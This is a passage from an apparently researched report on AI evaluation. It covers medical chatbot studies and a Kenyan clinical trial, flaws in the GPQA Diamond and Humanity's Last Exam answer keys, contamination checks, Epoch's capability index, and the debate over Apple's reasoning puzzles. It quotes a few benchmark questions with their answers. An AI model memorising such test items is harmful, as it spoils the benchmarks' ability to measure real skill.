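Participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients in a written scenario. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the answer more seriously. The data come from August to October 2024, before o1's full release, and none of the three models was a reasoning model. A newer model that asks better questions might close much of the gap, though higher exam scores would not show that it had. On a web page about the study, the researchers concluded that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". This is broader than their finding, since the same chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji concludes more narrowly that, for now, patients should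 not rely on public chatbots for diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care.

### Models and doctors on difficult cases

The best evidence of clinical skill comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which tested o1-preview on 143 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases, and it did better than doctors on the 101 cases with a human baseline. Some of the 143 cases may have been in its training data. Accuracy was 79.8% on cases published before the training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

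For a more realistic test, the researchers used the records of 76 emergency department patients at a Boston hospital. The records were private, so o1 is very unlikely to have seen them in training. At three points in each patient's stay, o1 and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses using only what the record contained at that time. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, they nearly always said they couldn't tell. The table gives the share of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

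| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, as saying that the model works with "the messy real-world data of the emergency department". This result does not fit the critics' usual complaint that models succeed only on tidy exam questions.

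Still, o1 was right about only nine more patients than the better doctor at triage, and two more at admission. Two doctors are also a small sample of the profession. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but the researchers dropped the word "superhuman" from the version in *Science*. In that version, they also point out that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment first and who can go home. On another set of cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses too dangerous to miss. And o1 worked from notes by nurses and doctors who had already questioned and examined the patient, which is the step that went wrong when members of the public used a chatbot.

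Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked on six unpublished cases with or without GPT-4. Brodeur and colleagues give the median scores as 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

On five other cases, about how to treat a patient, however, doctors using GPT-4 did about as well as the model alone. The median score was 41% for doctors with GPT-4, 42% for GPT-4 alone and 34% for doctors with their usual resources. o1-preview scored 89% on the same cases, but nobody has shown with them how much of that improvement doctors would get from using it.

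### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of the patients. Penda partnered with OpenAI to build AI Consult, a tool that reads an officer's notes during the visit and displays advice or warnings without being asked. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI presented the work as an effort to close the "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and how people use them.

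Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether fewer errors led to healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. They enrolled patients between April and July 2025 and analysed results for 9,347 of them. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

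Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result was not statistically significant. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, officers in the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the others saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Treatment failed for only about 20 patients per 1,000, so even an excellent tool could have prevented only a few failures.

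The officers' documented decisions did improve. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI, while the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Some of this may reflect better record-keeping, because the experts worked from the notes. The researchers found no significant differences in how often officers used antibiotics correctly or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

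As in the other studies, people often did not act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's choice to follow or disregard it was justified in only 28.4% of cases. A trial in which officers had to respond to every warning might have shown a larger effect, but this one tested the tool as clinicians would ordinarily use it.

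Press coverage could choose which of these findings to emphasize. NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the research centres involved, used the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), which is accurate but omits the main outcome, given in the text below it. Michigan Public (2026) opened its report with an officer who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect, and said she would have missed it without the tool. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One case can't show that the tool works, but this one does show a limit of the trial, because treating a heart defect early may prevent harm long after the 14-day follow-up.

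The trial has other limits. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, so there may have been less to improve than in a typical clinic. Officers in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they had learned from the tool, which would make the groups more alike. The researchers found no sign that the tool had caused serious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### From a correct answer to a healthier patient

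Passing a licensing exam shows that a model has broad medical knowledge and can apply it to a complete description of a case, but not that it can get such a description from a frightened or forgetful patient. The emergency cases are evidence of real clinical skill, because o1 matched or beat experienced doctors on unedited records it had almost certainly never seen. However, o1 still relied on someone competent having gathered the facts in those records.

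Only a trial that follows patients can establish that a model benefits them, and its result depends on much more than the model. The Kenyan trial is poor evidence that GPT-4o lacked medical skill, since the experts approved of most of its advice and the officers often disregarded it. Because patient outcomes depend on more than the model's skill, o1's results in Boston cannot show that a hospital's patients would do better if it bought the model.

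Larger trials could narrow the uncertainty, but they would be slow and expensive. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare outcomes such as deaths and hospital admissions. Their own trial was published about a year after the last enrolment, and by then OpenAI had released several models stronger than the one tested.

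## Graduate-level science questions

Once models began to pass law and medical exams written for people, researchers started writing harder questions specifically to test models. GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam became the two standard sets. GPQA Diamond includes only questions that specialists could answer. Humanity's Last Exam was limited to questions that models could not answer, which made it very hard but also let in many questions whose official answers were wrong.

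### GPQA Diamond

GPQA contains 448 four-option multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how GPQA's creators tested it on people. Specialists who had a PhD in the field, or were studying for one, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes identified afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, even though they could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average.

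One question, which Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* prints in full, asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell apart two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Under the uncertainty principle, a state's energy is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the state's lifetime, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that. The arithmetic is quick, but someone who has never learned the principle would hardly know what to search for.

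The Diamond set consists of the 198 questions that the specialists answered correctly and that no more than one of three outsiders got right. This rule makes it hard to say how well people do on Diamond. Many leaderboards quote the scores of 65% and 34% for Diamond, although those scores come from the wider collection. labindex, a site that collects details of benchmarks, gives 81.3% for specialists on Diamond itself, but the questions were chosen partly because the specialists did well on them. The rule also limited the outsiders' score to at most one third, so a fair human baseline would require testing new people.

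GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. In Vals AI's tests, the first version of GPT-4o scored 50%, o1 73% and GPT-5 86%. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 96.3%, in the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranking by Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently. That is well above every figure for specialists, who each answered questions only in their own field. The claim that models outperform specialists on short, hard science questions has therefore held up, even without a clean human baseline.

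The test can no longer distinguish between the best models. Vals AI stopped running it on new models, and in its final ranking, from September 2026, the top twelve were within 2.5 points, or five questions, of one another. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". It recommends that new tests give up at least one familiar feature, such as being text-only, easy to grade or within the ability of human experts.

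### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, organised a much larger effort to write an exam too difficult for the models. They describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*. Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries wrote questions in over a hundred subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. One question gives the text of a Roman tombstone in Palmyrene script and asks for a translation. Another asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

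Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A short-answer question advanced only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed this stage. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection. The first public release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI, and the set had 2,500 after a period of public review. The best 50 questions each won $5,000, and the next 500 each won $500.

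The first scores were very low: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.0% for o1. The organisers took this as evidence of a marked gap between models and human experts, but acknowledged that the scores were low partly by design. The design deserves more weight, because scores on questions selected for being ones that models had failed are a poor measure of how much the models know. The table of results also has no human score, and a chemistry professor would presumably get most of the questions wrong too, since the exam covers subjects as varied as Biblical Hebrew and category theory.

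Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, recognise that the exam was designed so that models would score low. They argue that the later rise, to 38.3% for the best model by January 2026, means only that models have become better at the kinds of questions the exam contains. They are right that a business can't use an exam so heavy in mathematics to find the best model for customer service. The organisers say that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. But getting better at unfamiliar graduate-level questions in dozens of subjects would be a considerable gain in capability, unless the models were just learning the answers to this exam's questions.

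### Why the filter let in wrong answers

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the question passes a screen that selects questions models fail.

Suppose that contributors submitted 70,000 questions and that 5% of them, or 3,500, had wrong answer keys. A model will rarely give the same wrong answer as the key, so nearly all 3,500 pass the filter. If 13,000 questions pass in total, the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 27%. The 5% is invented, and many of the real attempts were probably repeated tries at the same question, but any filter of this kind concentrates errors in the same way.

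Repeated attempts could add to the errors, because a contributor who keeps changing a question until the models fail may introduce a mistake instead of making it harder, and the question passes the filter either way. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the expert reviewers, who should catch such mistakes, spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. GPQA Diamond's rule that outsiders should fail also favours questions with wrong official answers, but the benchmark guarded against this by requiring specialists working independently to arrive at the official answer.

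### Audits and corrected versions

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. It used independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

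One disputed question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms, each lasting about a millisecond. Theory suggests that it would be neither a gas at room temperature nor chemically inert. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, an online discussion of the audit, Metacelsus suspected that the question writers had aimed for "gotchas" instead of depth. One would expect this from contributors trying to defeat a model.

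In response, the organisers had experts review a set of questions in biology, chemistry and health. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, a rate the organisers described as normal for hard tests of this kind. The two results are closer than they look, because expert disagreement differs from contradiction in the literature and the reviews used different rules for flagging a question. Even the lower figure is large for a test on which developers advertise gains of a few points. Neither figure can be applied to the whole exam, because chemistry, biology and medicine make up less than a fifth of it.

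FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had checked. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times, and experts at Alibaba, the Chinese company where the researchers work, made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Where the faults seemed fixable, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and 1,143 questions were corrected. Some of these had faults only in the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect scores. Nobody could settle whether the remaining 689 were valid.

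One repaired question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. Test-takers had to give the share of the draft that would be accepted if the same model did both. The official answer was "less than 1", because of tiny rounding differences between computer operations. The corrected answer is the theoretical value, exactly 1. An engineer might defend the original answer, so it isn't always easy to tell a wrong answer key from an unclear question.

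Zhai and colleagues then tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. The table shows seven of the models, and its last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer the researchers had changed.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
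| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

The gain on all questions is about a quarter of the gain on the changed ones, which implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the wording or the answer. These faults made every model look weaker than it was. As with ImageNet, the ranking was more reliable than the scores, since the models were in the same order before and after the changes.

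The errors also made the models look more overconfident, because some of the answers they were sure of were right but had been marked wrong. The exam asks models how sure they are of each answer, and early results showed high confidence in answers marked wrong. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63% to 28% after the corrections.

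These gains may be somewhat overstated. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when deciding which questions were faulty and how to repair them, so they were more likely to find an error where models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Experts made the final decisions, but a team with no access to the models' answers would have avoided this bias. Artificial Analysis now runs its own revised version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge.

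### What a perfect solver would score

Suppose a test has 200 short-answer questions and 10% of the answer keys are wrong. A solver who always gives the right answer will match the 180 correct keys and none of the 20 wrong ones, for a score of 90%. On a multiple-choice test, the score can be slightly higher, because when none of the four options is right, the solver has to guess and will match the key a quarter of the time. If all 20 questions with wrong keys were like that, the expected score would be 92.5%.

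Suppose a model scores 95% on the short-answer test. Even if it got all 180 sound questions right, it must have matched 10 of the 20 wrong keys. It may have seen the official answers during training. It may also have made the same mistakes as the question writers, which is plausible when the key reflects a common misconception or when a slip in the wording makes the intended answer obvious. Or the auditors may have overestimated the number of wrong keys. A score above the ceiling shows that at least one of these happened, but we need further evidence to tell which.

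GPQA Diamond may be in this position. According to labindex, Epoch AI estimated that about 8% of the questions, or about 16 of the 198, might be invalid. GPT-6 Astra missed only about seven questions, so it must have matched the official answer on at least nine of the doubtful ones. That is weak evidence of memorisation, because a well-informed reader can sometimes recognise the intended answer to an ambiguous question. Still, the last few points on this test measure something other than skill in science. 0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, a brief summary of an audit of GPQA and two other tests, reports that the best models score around 98% once the faulty questions are fixed.

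The ceiling is much lower on Humanity's Last Exam. If a quarter of the text-only questions are faulty and a perfect solver matches the key on up to a fifth of those, it would score between about 75% and 80% on the original version. The best score listed by AI Stats, a site that collects published results, is 64.7%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Two more Anthropic models scored 64.5% in June. On that estimate, these models are about 10 to 15 points below the ceiling, rather than the 35 points that a maximum of 100% would imply. However, they used tools, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the first results from 2025.

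### Looking for contamination

Both sets of questions were public long before developers trained the current models. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, that model's training data runs to April 2026. A developer can search its training data for the questions, but outsiders have to trust the result it reports, and a simple search will miss a paraphrase or translation. Outsiders have three main ways to check for themselves.

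One way to check whether a model has already seen test questions is to keep some of them private. Scale Labs holds back a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam and compares models' scores on the private and public sets. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably seen them. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, and a small private set gives a wide margin of error. Private questions also stop being fully private when a tester sends them to a model on the developer's own servers. And if a developer trains a model on thousands of imitation exam questions, its scores will rise on both sets, so the comparison won't detect this preparation.

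Testers can also rewrite questions by changing the numbers, the wording or the options. A simple change is to shuffle the options, as in Vals AI's two sample prompts, which show the energy question with its options in different orders. Shuffling stops a model from relying on a memorised letter, but a model that has memorised the answer itself can still pick it out. Larger changes catch more memorisation, but they can also make a question harder, as with the altered medical questions. Rewriting can also miss contamination, because a model that learned the method from a leaked solution may solve the new version.

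The third method is to use questions written after the model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps collecting new problems from programming competitions. A model cannot have memorised a problem that did not exist when it was trained, but the new problem may closely resemble an old one, and this year's problems may be harder or easier than last year's. Developers may also use material newer than the stated cut-off date in later stages of training. The questions soon predate the cut-off dates of newer models, so someone has to keep paying for more.

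Wrong answer keys offer a fourth, accidental test of memorisation. A model that had memorised the published answers to Humanity's Last Exam would repeat the wrong ones. In the trial by Zhai and colleagues, the models gave the original answer to only 8% to 20% of the changed questions, and the corrected answer to 43% to 52%. Some of the original answers they gave were correct, because only the wording had needed repair. This is good evidence that in early 2026 the leading models were mostly working out their answers rather than recalling them. It doesn't apply to models trained since then, and the corrected answers are now public too.

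### Joining many tests on one scale

When a test saturates, it also stops being useful for measuring progress over time. A model from 2023 may score near zero on a new test, and a model from 2026 near 100% on an old one, so no single test can compare them well. Epoch AI tries to solve this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with funding from Google DeepMind.

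The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a number for its ability, and each test a number for its difficulty and another for its slope. The formula is:

score = sigmoid(slope × (model ability − test difficulty))

The sigmoid, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's ability equals the test's difficulty, x is 0 and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as ability increases. In its description of the method, Epoch AI gives the example of two tests that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

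| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For a model with an ability of 150, the gap between ability and difficulty is 4.6. On ARC-AGI, x is therefore 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, and sigmoid(0.97) is about 72%. A model needs to gain about 13 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but 35 points on WeirdML.

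Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit those scores. This is possible because some models have been tested on several benchmarks. If an old model was tested on A and B and a new one on B and C, their scores on B link A and C. A model needs at least four scores that are neither very high nor very low, because a score near 0% or 100% lies on the flat part of the curve and reveals little about ability. The best models now score so high on GPQA Diamond that it adds little information about them. The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

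According to Epoch AI, the leading models have gained 14 points a year on this scale since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If equal point gains represent equal gains in capability, the pace of progress more than doubled.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, accepts that the index puts models in roughly the right order, but argues that it doesn't show how far apart they are. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better. The sigmoid doesn't solve this problem. With a slope of 1, it makes the step from 27% to 50% worth one unit of ability and the step from 50% to 88% worth two. A straight line would make the second step only about 1.7 times as large as the first. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues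 tried a curve with a straight middle section and that it fitted the data just as well, so the scores alone don't determine which distances are right.

Lewis considers the exact shape of the curve a fairly minor issue, since changing it would leave the overall trend much the same. A more serious worry is that the tests changed along with the models. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024, at about the time developers began to build models for such tasks. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier ones. The index may therefore have started to measure newer models mainly on what they do best, which would make progress seem to speed up. Lewis calls this explanation "far from conclusive", because the same pattern would appear if the acceleration were real and the formula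 had handled the steeper tests correctly.

Epoch AI maintains in its FAQ that the scale is linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It does not claim that usefulness or anything else people care about rises linearly with the index. Ho and colleagues also concede that one number can't fully describe a model. For instance, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that uses images.

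Their best defence is that the index predicts results that weren't used to build it. They compared it with time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR of the longest tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. If the index captured only the order of the models, it would be unlikely to do so well. But the result doesn't fully answer Lewis, who points out that METR's tasks also become more demanding partway up the scale, so the two measures could share the same distortion.

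Epoch AI also looked for the acceleration in narrower sets of results and found it in a group of mathematics tests and in METR's time horizons, but not in WeirdML. The case for faster progress since 2024 is therefore reasonable but depends partly on which tests one trusts. The finding that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4o holds whether or not progress sped up.

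## Puzzles that models were said to be unable to solve

People have argued about whether a low score on a puzzle proves that a model lacks an ability. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, failed completely on larger versions of some classic puzzles. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a set of games that people could solve but on which leading models scored below 1%. Six months later a model scored 99.9%. In both cases, some of the failures came from how the testers set up the test.

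### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles, chosen because they could be made harder in small steps without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs to another peg, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
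| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is present | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The researchers increased n, collected 25 answers from each model at each size and checked every move with a simulator. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. They also tested o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the pieces of words that language models produce.

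The ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. Each model wrote less working as the puzzles approached the size at which it failed, even though most of its token budget was unused. When the researchers put the full solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though they acknowledged that puzzles cover a narrow range of reasoning tasks.

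### The length of a Tower of Hanoi answer

To move n discs in the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 discs on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n discs take 2ⁿ − 1. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen says was mostly written by Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write down. Listing the moves for 15 discs would therefore take about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit in Apple's tests, so even a model that knew every move would fail.

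Long answers also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each move right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all m moves right with probability pᵐ. The last column of the table assumes p = 0.999.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
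| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

A tester who checked only whether the whole answer was right would see this model almost always succeed with five discs and almost always fail with twelve, even though its skill at choosing each move stayed the same.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs. They pointed out that the models had failed long before they reached their output limit, and Lawsen accepts this. Lawsen argues that the models chose to stop, and one did write that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". But an answer cut short would contain only correct moves, whereas the models in Apple's tests made wrong ones, typically at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten.

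Accumulated small errors are a better explanation. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which models listed the opening moves of a ten-disc solution, with the disc labels shuffled so that a memorised answer would be useless. Accuracy fell as the list grew longer, as a formula for accumulating random errors predicted. Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out a related explanation by running DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero, which removes randomness. It still failed, and at a slightly smaller puzzle size. That result does not exclude accumulated errors, because a model can make mistakes without randomness. However, a constant error rate can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

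Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions. This shows that the models knew the method, but it is weak evidence that they could have worked it out themselves, because such programs are standard and were very likely in their training data.

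### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's most damaging criticism was that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. When the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can't get across under the rules. Apple's researchers had used a three-person boat for puzzles of that size and counted every answer as a failure. In their revision, they kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and argued that their finding still held because most models had already failed at three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution.

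In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, which Apple had used for three pairs. With a four-person boat, it reliably took 100 pairs across in nearly 200 crossings, but this needs only a simple routine that works for any number of pairs: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the steps repeat. The model did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, a much smaller puzzle with very few solutions. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and Apple's result for this puzzle did not apply to reasoning models in general.

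### The failures that remained

Failures on the Tower of Hanoi were harder to dismiss. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, to keep each answer short. It still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four discs and often moved the same discs back and forth. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), a model made one move at a time and saw the new position after each. It failed at the same sizes as before.

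These experiments are good evidence that the limit on output length was not the main cause. They are weaker evidence about reasoning, because a model that starts in the middle of a solution has to work out from the positions of the discs which stage it has reached. Other ways of dividing the work succeeded. *LEAD* (2026) reports that models became much more reliable at the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping when the researchers isolated each step, and that this mattered more than keeping the text short. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that completed more than a million steps, the length of a 20-disc solution, without a mistake.

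Models have also become better at long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that larger models could carry out more steps, and that more reasoning let them do more in a single turn. A small gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the number of steps a model can complete without a mistake. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9% that rises to 693 steps.

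The weakness persisted in 2026. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 to recover a hidden logical formula one term at a time. Each question gave the earlier terms and 32 rows of data and asked for the next term. A random guess had a 1 in 220 chance of being right. With 15 earlier terms, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 10 times out of 10 and Opus 4.8 six times. With 255 earlier terms, GPT-5.6 Sol was right once in 100 attempts and Opus 4.8 was never right. When the models could write and run code, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 88% of the 255-term questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 98%. Server errors caused most of GPT-5.6 Sol's misses.

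Shojaee and colleagues had banned tools. They compared their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. This rule is reasonable for testing what a model can do unaided. But a model that writes a correct program for an unfamiliar problem has also understood something about it, and anyone who needs the problem solved will let the model use a computer.

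### Competence and performance

Psychologists had dealt with similar arguments about infants and animals by distinguishing competence from performance. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, because they have poor control of their hands. But they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall.

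Sometimes a fairer test confirms the failure. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but they might just have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for human language.

Firestone recommends giving machines the limits that people have, giving people the limits that machines have, or adapting the task to each. One experiment gave people a limit of image-recognition software, which had to choose labels from a fixed list. The software had labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", an error that seemed to show that its perception was nothing like a person's. When people also had to choose from such labels, they tended to agree with the software more often than chance would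 predict.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies the same reasoning to language models. In one study, people outperformed models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf also argue that a model's success should not be dismissed merely because its method differs from a person's. In their view, a model that looked up memorised sums would not be competent at addition, but one with a general method would be, however strange the method.

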